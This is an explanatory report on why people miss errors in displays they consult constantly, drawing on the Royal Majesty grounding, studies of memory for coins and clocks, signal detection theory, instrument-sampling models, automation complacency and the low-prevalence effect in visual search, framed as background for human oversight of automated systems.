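# Why people miss errors in displays they consult constantly, and what this means for human oversight of automated systems

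## Looking at a display every day and missing what it shows

People look at clocks, gauges, alarms and status screens many times a day and often fail to notice when one of them is wrong. This failure has been studied by psychologists who work on attention and memory, by accident investigators, and by specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It matters for human oversight because overseers know an automated system mostly through its displays, and they have to correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. In this report, a display is anything that shows a person the state of a system or of the world, from a wall clock or a warning light to the output of an AI model.

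### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed they were some 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and reconstructed the voyage in detail in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

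The fault was small. The ship took its position from a GPS receiver, which calculates latitude and longitude from satellite signals. About 52 minutes after departure on June 9, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated at the connector, and within another twenty minutes the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. It then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which moves the last known position forward according to the ship's speed and compass heading. That calculation left out the wind and the sea, which were pushing the ship steadily west-southwest, so the calculated position grew less accurate.

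The receiver signalled the switch with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on its screen showed two short codes, SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning). The screen measured 3 by 3.5 inches, the codes were much smaller than the normal status information, and the receiver stood in the chart room behind the bridge console. Nothing changed at the console, where the officer on watch usually sat. The main display there was a radar screen overlaid with an electronic map. The map got its position from the autopilot, which got it from the GPS receiver. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. On the last evening, the map still showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track.

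The autopilot even had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded loudly whenever the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver had fallen back on dead reckoning too, it used the same speed and compass inputs as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

The error lasted about 33.5 hours, based on the NTSB's times for the cable failure and the grounding (its text gives "more than 34 hours"). Throughout that time, the master, the ship's captain, required the officers to plot the position by hand every hour, and they took the coordinates from the GPS screen. They also used the positions on that screen to record the ship's speed every hour, making 32 entries from 3 p.m. on the first day to 10 p.m. on the second. The codes SOL and DR should have been visible each time. All the watch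 officers testified that they had not seen the codes, but that they knew what the codes meant and had seen them on earlier occasions. The crew noticed them immediately after the grounding. The hand plotting could not reveal the error because the map used the same GPS receiver, so the plotted positions were certain to agree with it.

Several other sources would have exposed the error. The ship carried a Loran-C receiver, which works out position from radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, while the second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two receivers, because regular comparisons should have revealed the discrepancy. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the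 harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB wrote that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". On the last evening, the chief officer picked up a radar target at about the time and place he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away, that marked a wreck. Glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye, and he later explained that the displays had made confirmation seem unnecessary. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light to him, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. Nantucket would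 have appeared on the radar if he had switched it from its 6-mile to its 12-mile range.

### The trusted display and the one everybody knows is wrong

An office wall clock that has run twelve minutes fast for years is the opposite case, because the people who work under it know about the error. They check the time on their phones and eventually stop paying attention to what the clock shows. If it stopped, or if someone corrected it without telling them, they might not notice for days.

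The office workers no longer take in a clock they know to be unreliable, whereas the officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their position display and missed its rare error. The officers used the display every hour and gave it more weight than the lights outside the window. An explanation that fits one case may therefore fail in the other. The office workers lose almost nothing by ignoring the clock, so saving attention seems enough to explain why they do it. This explanation is less convincing for the officers, because a wrong position can lead to the loss of the ship, unless they thought an error so unlikely that looking for one would waste effort. Trust might explain why the officers missed the error, but it cannot explain why people ignore a clock that nobody trusts. The remedies also differ, because someone can repair or remove the clock, but nobody on the Royal Majesty knew that anything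 needed repair.

People can trust one part of a display while discounting another. On earlier voyages, the Royal Majesty's satellite reception had occasionally broken up, usually for a few minutes, which the crew called "chopping". The receiver would chirp and show the codes SOL and DR, then return to normal. The NTSB suggests that the officers "perhaps had learned to pay little attention" to the codes. If so, they discounted these warnings while trusting the position figures on the same small screen, after three and a half years of good service.

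The "perhaps" is needed because no officer testified to having learned this, and the crew had complained much less about chopping since the cruise line moved the antenna four months earlier. The NTSB also offers another explanation. Chopping usually set off the loud position alarm and made the radar map jump about, so the officers may have come to wait for the alarm and stopped looking at the codes, which were the primary evidence. The aviation researchers Wiener and Curry had described this pattern in 1980 as an inversion of primary and backup.

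### What daily exposure leaves in memory

Experiments on memory for everyday objects show that people often do not know what something looks like, even after looking at it thousands of times.

In a classic 1979 study, Nickerson and Adams asked people to draw a US penny from memory. According to a review by Castel, Nazarian and Blake (2015), *Attention and Incidental Memory in Everyday Settings*, participants found it hard to recall all the features in their right places and often mixed in features from the other side. People did somewhat better at recognizing the coin. When asked to pick the real penny out of 15 designs, a little over 40% chose correctly, according to iceman in *how well do you know the penny*, a short item on a sports website. Guessing would have given about 7%, so people remembered something about the penny, but not much considering they had handled it for years.

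Rubin and Kontis (1983), in *A schema for common cents*, followed this up by asking 125 students to draw both sides of four coins. The head on the penny faces right, but 70 students drew it facing left and 42 drew it facing right. The most common arrangement of the heads side was the same for all four coins, although the real arrangements differ. When another 75 students designed an imaginary 2-, 7- or 20-cent piece, the same arrangement appeared again. Rubin and Kontis infer that people remember a general pattern for coins and use it to fill in the details. They also point out that people don't need to remember more, because size, colour and edge are enough to tell the coins apart. People confused the Susan B. Anthony dollar with the quarter, which it resembled in size and colour, even though their designs were quite different.

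French and Richards (1993) studied how people draw a clock face with Roman numerals, which typically shows four as IIII instead of the usual IV. Richards, French and Harris (1996), in *Does clock-watching make you clockwise?*, summarise the finding that people who drew the clock from memory typically wrote IV, while people who copied it typically wrote IIII. The copies show that the odd numeral is easy enough to see when the task calls for it. In their own experiments, Richards and colleagues warned some people that they would have to draw the clock from memory and surprised others with the task. Both groups were more likely than the copiers to draw the numerals upright, although on the real face they turn toward the centre.

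People can fail to notice even things that might save their lives, which matter far more than the details of coins and numerals. Castel, Vendetti and Holyoak (2012) report an example in *Fire drill*, a study of their own department at the University of California, Los Angeles. After a safety class, Holyoak had looked for the nearest fire extinguisher and found it inches from the doorknob he had been turning for 25 years. The researchers then visited 54 staff and students in their offices and asked each where the nearest extinguisher was. Every floor had six, bright red and in plain sight, and the nearest was never more than about 25 feet from the office door. The participants had occupied their offices for 4.9 years on average, and the building had had a fire drill the week before. Only 13 of the 54 (24%) gave the right location, and years in the office made no significant difference. When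 asked to go and find an extinguisher, however, 92% did so within five seconds of leaving the room.

Two months later the team went back to 35 of the same people. All of them now knew where the extinguisher was, so one deliberate search had taught them a location they hadn't learned in years of walking past it. 80% could also say where the hallway clock was and 96% where the drinking fountain was, but only 26% could say where the nearest fire alarm was. The alarm is as red and as important as the extinguisher, and almost nobody ever needs to use either.

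Using a display regularly does not guarantee knowing it either. Castel and colleagues' review describes a study in the same building, where regular lift users recalled the layout of the button panel very poorly. With the labels covered, most could still point to the button they used for their own floor, but few could find the one for the first floor. Deliberate study, by contrast, works quickly. In *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins*, people who had studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute recalled it better than the penny they saw every day.

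It is less clear whether people realize what they don't know. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Apple of the Mind's Eye* describes an experiment in which students were fairly confident in their drawings of the Apple logo, yet only one drew it accurately, and fewer than half picked it out from a set of similar shapes. In the extinguisher study, confidence was low, at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and people who felt surer were more often right. People may notice their ignorance more readily when asked for a location than when asked for a picture.

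All of these experiments test what people can remember once the object is out of sight, which leaves open what they perceived while looking at it. Twelve people in the extinguisher study said that they had "seen" the place before but had not "noticed" the extinguisher. They may have failed to perceive it or failed to remember it, and psychologists still dispute how to tell the two apart. None of the experiments showed people a wrong reading to see whether they would catch it. For the Royal Majesty, they show only that we can't assume an officer who has read a screen 32 times has taken in everything on it.

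### How to count a missed error

Most studies that show people errors score their responses using signal detection theory, a mathematical framework that psychologists adopted from work on radar. Each time, the display is either right or wrong, and the person either reports an error or does not.

| | Person reports an error | Person reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Display is wrong | Hit | Miss |
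| Display is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A miss is an error or event that occurred but that nobody reported. A false alarm is a warning when nothing was wrong, whether it comes from a person who raises a needless query or a smoke detector set off by toast. The base rate is how often the error occurs among all occasions. When it is low, accuracy is a poor score. If a display is wrong once in a thousand readings, a person who never reports anything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every error.

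People may miss errors because they have trouble telling a wrong display from a right one, or because they require a lot of evidence before reporting an error. Signal detection theory treats these separately, calling the ability to tell the displays apart sensitivity and the amount of evidence required the response criterion. Both are calculated from the hit rate H (the share of wrong displays that the person reports) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of correct displays that the person reports as wrong). In the standard model, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations.

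Suppose one inspector catches 84% of errors and queries 16% of correct readings, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of 0. A second inspector catches only 50% of errors but queries 2.3% of correct readings, which also gives a d′ of about 2. The second inspector discriminates as well as the first but misses about three times as many errors, only because this inspector needs stronger evidence before querying a reading.

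We can't calculate such rates from a single voyage, but the distinction still helps explain what happened on the Royal Majesty. Two tiny codes in another room were weak evidence of a fault, and larger letters or a continuous alarm would have made it easier to detect. But the second officer did not doubt the map even after the lookouts reported red lights and discoloured water. He demanded so much evidence that larger letters might not have helped much.

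### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people miss errors in displays they consult constantly, and more than one may apply to the same person. The first is that attention is limited, so people sensibly give little of it to a display that hardly ever changes what they ought to do. The second is that people see what they expect a display to show, so they miss rare departures. The third is learned ignoring, in which repetition without consequence, and especially false alarms, can teach people to tune out a display even when it shows something they need to know. The fourth is trust. People who have found a system reliable check it less than they should, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency.

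## First explanation: ignoring a display can be a sensible use of attention

Looking at a display takes time and attention that a person could use for something else. Someone who checked every clock and gauge against a second one would get little else done and would hardly ever find an error. On this explanation, people miss errors because they have good reason to look less, since they lose less from an occasional miss than they would from constant checking.

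### What a wrong clock can still tell

The explanation works best for displays that people know to be wrong. In decision theory, a reading's value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by using the reading than by acting without it. If the person would act the same way whatever the display showed, that value is zero and they lose nothing by ignoring the display.

The office clock that runs twelve minutes fast is almost as useful as a correct clock, because anyone who knows about the error can subtract twelve minutes. Stepney (2012), in *stopped clock is never right*, makes the same point about a watch that loses a minute every hour, which its owner can correct while reading it. A stopped clock can't be corrected this way because its hands look the same at every hour, so its owner would need another clock to work out the time.

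Lewis Carroll joked about this in *The Two Clocks*. A clock that loses a minute a day is right only once every 720 days, the time it takes to lose twelve hours, whereas a stopped clock is right twice a day. The stopped clock is therefore better if we count correct moments. Futility Closet's *Timeless Reason* (2009) gives the end of the joke, in which a reader asks how to know when eight o'clock has come. Carroll's advice is to keep watching the stopped clock, because at the very moment it is right, it will be eight o'clock.

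People lose nothing by ignoring the stopped clock, since anyone who believed it would be wrong by three hours on average. People who ignore the fast clock do lose something, because they have to get the time elsewhere. Checking a phone for five seconds twelve times a day takes a minute in total, and some may prefer that to doing the subtraction. Without a phone, they might miss a train that the clock would have helped them catch.

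The size of an error therefore matters less than how predictable it is. A clock that is right on average but can be up to fifteen minutes off either way is less useful than one that is always twelve minutes fast. Correcting for a known error also has a risk. If someone corrects the office clock without telling anyone, everyone who still subtracts twelve minutes will be twelve minutes late, while people who ignore the clock will be unaffected.

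### When a trusted display is worth checking

With a trusted display, people do use the reading, and the question is whether to check it first. Let p be the chance that the reading is wrong, q the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of the check, in the same unit as L. A person who doesn't check loses p × L on average. A person who checks pays c and still loses p × (1 − q) × L, because some errors get past the check. Checking is cheaper when c + p(1 − q)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

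p × q × L > c

Suppose a display is wrong once in 10,000 readings, and a check takes 0.1 minute (six seconds) and finds 80% of errors. If an undetected error wastes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, a check saves 0.0001 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.08 minutes on average. That is less than the 0.1 minute it takes, so the person should not check. If the error wastes 10,000 minutes, or about a week, the same check saves 0.8 minutes on average, eight times as long as it takes, and the person should check every time. Checking saves time overall when an undetected error would waste more than 1,250 minutes.

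In the 1,000-minute case, a person who never checks misses one error in 10,000 readings, on average, and loses 1,000 minutes. A person who always checks spends 1,000 minutes checking and loses another 200 to errors that the checks don't find. The person who never checks misses more errors but loses 200 fewer minutes in total.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one good reading in a hundred, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to sort out, this adds an average of about 0.1 minute to every check. That doubles c, so a check is worthwhile only if the loss is more than about 2,500 minutes.

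The kind of check also matters. The hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty relied on the GPS receiver itself, so it had no chance of revealing an error in that receiver (q = 0) and was worthless for that purpose, however large the potential loss. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver could have revealed the error. Suppose a comparison took two dollars' worth of an officer's time and had an 80% chance of finding the error. Against a loss of $7 million, it would have been worth making if the chance that the position was wrong and would lead to such an accident was more than about one in 2.8 million. The officers knew that the receiver sometimes lost its signal, so it is hard to see how they could have thought the chance was that low.

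That calculation includes the whole loss, most of which fell on the cruise line. The officer on watch has to make the effort of checking, but most of the losses it prevents would fall on other people. Skipping a check can therefore make sense for the person at the display even when it is a bad choice for everyone who depends on the display.

### How often an ideal observer would look

The Royal Majesty example also overstates the value of any single comparison, because an officer who skips one can still find the error an hour later. People who monitor a display continuously mainly have to choose how often to look at it.

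John Senders, who studied how people monitor instruments, took his answer from communication engineering. If a signal contains no fluctuations faster than w cycles per second, 2w evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. A pointer with a w of 0.08 needs a look about every six seconds, and one with a w of 0.64 needs more than one look a second. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reprint the derivation, which goes on to the time each look takes. If A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the reading error the observer can tolerate, a look has to take in log₂(A/E) bits of information. At K seconds per bit, plus C seconds for moving the eyes and fixing on the dial, the instrument takes up this share of the observer's time:

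T = 2w × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

The total workload is the sum of the shares for all the instruments. If it is more than 1, nobody can keep up with them all.

Senders tested the theory in 1964 with five students, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students' looks per second came to 0.05 + 2.44w, close to the predicted 2w. With six dials, Senders got a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61w. People looked at the slow dials more often than the theory required and at the fast ones less often. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and found nearly the same pattern.

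The eye-tracking data also showed that people checked the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. How often they looked at a dial matched the speed of its pointer more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel than when they were in the corners, where the eyes had further to travel. This supports the idea that people look where it is useful and look less where it takes more effort, though they do so imperfectly. Participants pressed the key at the right moment for only about half of the crossings.

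Senders and colleagues acknowledged that people who use real instruments need to know whether a signal has gone outside its limits and seldom need to reconstruct it. The 1966 report therefore describes an observer whose uncertainty grows after each look, because the pointer may have moved and because the observer forgets the last reading. This observer follows the checking rule, but p, the chance that the pointer is outside its limits, rises over time. The observer looks again when p exceeds a threshold that depends on the cost of looking and the cost of an out-of-limits value.

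*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) works out how long a supervisor should wait between looks when each look is a chance to reset the controls. The method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, estimates the value of a look before anyone takes it. The supervisor finds the best setting for each possible reading, then averages the payoffs, weighted by how likely each reading is. The value of the look is how much that average exceeds the best payoff the supervisor could expect without looking.

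The best interval between checks depends on the risk. Suppose, as a simplified case, that faults occur at random, λ times per hour, and each wastes h minutes for every hour it goes unnoticed. A check takes c minutes and always finds the fault. If the observer checks every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total time lost per hour is c/T + λhT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). With a six-second check, one fault per 1,000 hours and a loss of 60 minutes per hour, the best interval is about 1.8 hours. If faults are a hundred times rarer, it becomes about 18 hours, and an observer who follows this schedule will take about nine hours, on average, to notice a fault.

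In the dial experiments, the pointers moved but the dials were always accurate. The theory covers uncertainty about the quantity displayed, but people who rely on a display also face uncertainty about whether it is accurate. The hourly readings on the Royal Majesty may have been frequent enough to follow a ship on a steady course, but the officers neglected to check the condition of the receiver.

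### When a miss counts as complacency

A miss does not prove neglect, because even an ideal observer misses things. Senders and colleagues pointed out that, with several instruments, one may need attention while the observer is busy with another, and the event can pass before the observer gets to it. Moray and Inagaki (2000) and Moray (2003) built on this to argue about when operators can be blamed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) summarises their argument that complacency means looking too seldom, so nobody can establish it without first working out how often an optimal observer would look. Moray called people who look less often than that complacent, people who look more often sceptical, and people who get it right "eutectic". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's point that calling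 operators complacent blames them when poor system design may be at fault.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied this standard to 24 people in a flight simulation. They used the set-up of a 1993 experiment on complacency and added an eye tracker. The participants steered with a joystick, managed the fuel and watched four engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most gauge malfunctions, and participants had ten seconds to deal with each one it missed. For some participants, the system always corrected 87.5% of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block and missed two. For others, it always corrected 56.25% and missed seven. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that the best strategy at either level was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds.

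At first, people with the consistently reliable system looked at the gauges less than the other groups and less than the model recommended, which met Moray's definition of complacency. But by the eighth of the twelve blocks, they were looking about as often as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson take this increase as evidence against complacency, which should grow as people get used to a reliable system. Yet this group continued to catch a smaller share of the failures, which suggests that looking less often was not the only problem.

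The model's ideal rate depends on how it counts losses. It scores the share of failures that a person misses, so missing two out of two counts the same as missing seven out of seven. If every failure were weighted equally instead, a look at the less reliable system would be worth about three and a half times as much as a look at the more reliable one, and people monitoring the reliable system could reasonably look less often. Whether the same eye movements are complacent or sensible can therefore depend on the scoring method. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the optimal rate is very hard to define in real supervisory work. Moray's standard is a good reason not to blame an operator just for missing something, but outside the laboratory it will seldom be possible to show that the operator was looking often enough, either.

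### Whether attention follows reliability

If people save their attention for where it is most useful, they should generally look more at a display that is often wrong than at one that is seldom wrong, provided the errors are equally serious. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays at once. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, so the worst was wrong six times as often as the best. Each person worked under both low and high workload.

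Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment. They also detected failures about equally well at all three levels of reliability, though less well under high workload. They overlooked about 2.5 times as many of the automation's misses (events it failed to report) as its false alarms. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default give one level of trust to the whole system, not a separate level to each display.

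This counts against the idea that people adjust their attention finely to each display's error rate. Treating the displays alike could still take less attention overall, since keeping track of three error rates takes attention too. But the explanation then predicts much less, because almost any way of looking could be called economical if we also count the effort of finding a better one.

There is better evidence that people respond to the benefits and drawbacks of looking. Eisma and colleagues describe three small experiments by Fleetwood, with five participants each, in which the length of people's glances changed with the points they could earn from a dial and how long they had to wait to see it. But these participants knew what was at stake, whereas with most everyday displays people have to estimate p and L for themselves.

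### Errors that nobody counts

People rarely know how often a display is wrong, and those who don't check it have little chance of finding out. Suppose a display is wrong once in 1,000 readings, and someone checks one reading in ten and finds 80% of the errors in those they check. They will find one error in about 12,500 readings. If they assume the unchecked readings were fine, they will think the display is wrong only that often. If a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes and a check takes six seconds (0.1 minutes), they will estimate that a check saves an average of 0.064 minutes, less than it takes, so they will stop checking. Each check actually saved an average of 0.8 minutes, eight times as long as it took. Once they stop, they find no more errors, so the display seems perfect.

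Careful counting helps, but it is slow when errors are rare. In the 1,000-minute example, checking stops being worthwhile when errors are rarer than one in 8,000. To be 95% confident that errors are that rare, a person would need to make about 30,000 checks in a row without finding one. At six seconds each, this would take 50 hours. Few people have that much evidence when they decide a display no longer needs checking.

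Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes how a system that is 99.99% reliable can be worse than one that is 99% reliable if users become complacent. That could not happen to someone who followed the checking rule with the right numbers, as long as the losses and the quality of their checks stayed the same, because fewer errors would leave them better off whether they checked or not. For the more reliable system to do more harm, its users would have to give up checks that were still worth making, after catching more than 99% of the less reliable system's errors. Lost skill could also make the more reliable system worse, as in Arbital's example of a driver who gets rusty and eventually crashes.

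Defenders of the explanation can reply that people don't need to count errors, because they will notice the consequences of the ones that matter. Someone who misses a train because of a slow clock will start checking the clock, and an error that never does any harm isn't worth finding. People can also learn from fault records, other users' accidents and occasional spot checks. Checking one reading in a hundred takes almost no effort, although in the example above it would find only one error in about 125,000 readings.

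This reply works well for common errors that do little harm, because people suffer the consequences often enough to correct their habits. It is much weaker for rare errors that do great harm. The first consequence may be the accident itself, as it was for the officers of the Royal Majesty. Until then, a person who has been lucky has the same experience as one whose display is safe to ignore.

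## Second explanation: people see what they expect the display to say

The second explanation is that people who know how a display usually looks need very little evidence to conclude that it looks that way again, and much more to conclude that it has changed. This would explain how someone can look straight at a wrong reading and take it for a normal one. Economy of attention explains why people look at a display less often than they might, but it doesn't explain this mistake.

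This explanation applies mainly to displays that people trust. It also applies to anyone who still reads the fast office clock and subtracts twelve minutes out of habit, but it can't explain why others in the office stopped reading it.

### Playing cards in the wrong colour

In the classic demonstration, reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) briefly showed each of 28 students five playing cards. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every glimpse, students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

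They needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognize normal cards and 114 to recognize wrong-coloured ones. By 350 milliseconds they had recognized every normal card, but after a full second they still failed on about one in ten of the wrong-coloured cards.

Students usually reported a wrong-coloured card as an ordinary one until they recognized what it was. Shown a red six of spades, they would confidently report the six of spades or the six of hearts. Of the 28 students, 27 made at least one such report. Half the students at some point blended the expected colour with the actual one, reporting, for example, a purple six of hearts or a six of clubs in red light. Sixteen at times could make no sense of the card. One of them, after seeing a red spade for 300 milliseconds, said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

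The paint does not seem to explain the purple cards. Bruner and Postman had to colour the cards by hand and could not quite match the red of a real card, but they used the same paint on the normal red cards, and only 15% of the students reported blended colours for those.

One student misreported the black three of hearts as the three of spades 44 times in a row. Bruner and Postman thought that people settle on a guess after very little confirmation, and a black heart looks enough like a spade to sustain the guess. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty had similar partial confirmation when a radar target appeared about where he expected the buoy.

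Students recognized wrong-coloured cards faster if they had already identified others. Those who met one before any other card needed 360 milliseconds, those who had already identified one needed 230, and those who had identified two or three needed 84. Practice with normal cards brought no improvement, which suggests that the students' expectations had changed and not just their skill. Bruner and Postman admit, however, that their design could not fully separate the two.

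They concluded that people resist seeing what contradicts their expectations, but this part of their interpretation is in doubt. According to FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Horner and Tung re-examined the experiment in 2011 with mixed results, which they called "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Slow recognition also doesn't require resistance, since people may just need more evidence to identify a combination they have never seen.

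### How a glance can miss something in plain view

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) offers an explanation of this kind for looked-but-failed-to-see errors, in which a person fails to respond to something clearly visible at or near the place where they were looking. The name comes from research on road accidents, because drivers who collide with a motorcyclist often insist that they looked where the motorcyclist was and saw nobody.

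The eyes rest on one point for about 200 to 250 milliseconds before jumping to the next. During this pause, called a fixation, a person could identify any one item within a certain area around that point, but doesn't have time to identify them all. Wolfe and colleagues give the example of a display with about 17 letters in that area. At a plausible rate of 20 letters a second, a person can identify four or five of them in one fixation. Even at 40 to 50 a second, the highest rate anyone would propose, a person could identify at most about 12.

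People therefore select only some items, and they tend to select those that share a feature, such as colour, with what they are looking for. Once they have selected an item, evidence builds up for several possible identities at once, and they recognize the item when the evidence for one identity reaches that identity's threshold. Unlikely identities have higher thresholds, which keeps people from jumping to strange conclusions on weak evidence.

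Each item also has a time limit. If no identity reaches its threshold in time, the person drops the item and moves on, even though they attended to it. A separate limit determines when they give up on the whole search.

People limit how long they spend on each item, which helps explain why they miss things they are actively looking for. In one task that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people searched arrays of photographs for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in three categories, such as fruit. Recognizing a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognizing the particular shoe. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones, although there is no reason to think they selected the category targets less often. Wolfe and colleagues infer that people had learned to move on before they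 could make the slower judgment.

People don't notice all this. They get a rough impression of the whole scene without selecting anything in particular, and they can't tell afterwards which items they selected. After a quarter of a second, they are likely to be convinced that they saw and understood whatever was there.

An engine temperature gauge has a needle, a scale and a small flag that appears when the sensor has failed. A driver who glances at the gauge wants to know whether the needle is in the middle, so they attend to the needle. They recognize the usual picture almost at once, because they have seen it thousands of times. They may never attend to the flag, although it is well within view. If they do, they need more evidence to recognize it, because they have never seen it there before, and they may look back at the road first. Either way, they come away with the impression that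 the gauge is normal.

Wolfe and colleagues did not test gauges, and the account fits a driver's glance better than a ship's officer copying coordinates from a screen. The officer looks for several seconds, long enough to take in two short codes, but he may spend all of that time on the digits. Wolfe and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists searching lung scans for small white nodules missed a large black gorilla that the experimenters had inserted, although most of the radiologists looked at or near it.

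The driver who never selected the flag and the driver who selected it but moved on too soon would both say they hadn't seen it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) made this kind of objection to a single account in the title of their reply to Wolfe and colleagues, *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*.

Misses also differ in whether they happen by chance or have a lasting cause. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people searching for a T among Ls miss 5 to 10% of the targets, and that missing one hardly changes the chance of missing it again in the same display, so a second look will usually find it. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes displays in which people missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicts (12.8% against 6.8%).

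Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why the officers of the Royal Majesty kept missing the codes. Even if they had a 90% chance of missing the codes each time they took the ship's position from the screen, the chance of missing them 32 times in a row would be only about 3% if each miss were independent. Two things could have made them miss the codes repeatedly, since the codes stayed small and the officers presumably kept expecting a normal screen, but the calculation doesn't show which mattered more.

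### Rare targets

If people need more evidence for unlikely things, they should miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in a task resembling X-ray luggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

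The effect also appears among professionals. WBUR (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30% of the cancers in these scans, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe, who took part in the research, said the difference between the two rates matters and warned against treating the 30% as a measure of how well the hospital's radiologists perform. Other differences between a clinic and a test session, such as interruptions, may explain some of the gap. Still, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* concludes that people's normal response to rare events could account for a substantial share of the cancers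 missed in breast screening.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So when a display can fail in many ways, faults may turn up fairly often overall, yet a particular fault may be so rare that people almost always miss it.

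The largest review is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a search where targets were present about half the time with one where they were present 1 to 30% of the time. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than their average. They had to exclude more than half of the eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

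In many of these experiments, people were told after each image whether they were right, which made the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeatedly being told "correct" after empty images teaches people that targets are rare. In some tasks without feedback, the prevalence effect reverses, and people start to count borderline cases as members of a category as examples of it become rarer. People who read displays at work seldom learn whether each reading was right, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how much rarity alone affects them.

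These searchers also knew they were looking for something. An officer who copies a position into a logbook isn't searching for an error, so may miss more than the searchers did.

### Demanding more evidence and giving up sooner

Caruso and colleagues found that the response criterion became much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. They found no reliable change in sensitivity (d′), which would have fallen if rarity made targets harder to tell from everything else. As Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people who search for rare targets typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, as expected if they demand more evidence before they report anything.

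Some of this is just good statistics. Let p be the base rate of errors in a display. To keep losses as low as possible, a person should report an error only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong display as from a right one, where:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If missing an error and raising a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1 when half of the readings are wrong, 9 when a tenth are wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is wrong. In the standard model, the corresponding criterion is c = ln β / d′.

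This lets us compare real searchers with an ideal one. Suppose an ideal searcher misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other images when half of the images contain a target, which gives a d′ of about 2.95. If this searcher follows the rule and treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, they will miss 23% of targets at a base rate of 10% and 53% at 1%. The people in the 2005 experiment missed 16% and 30% at those base rates, so they became stricter, but less so than the ideal searcher would.

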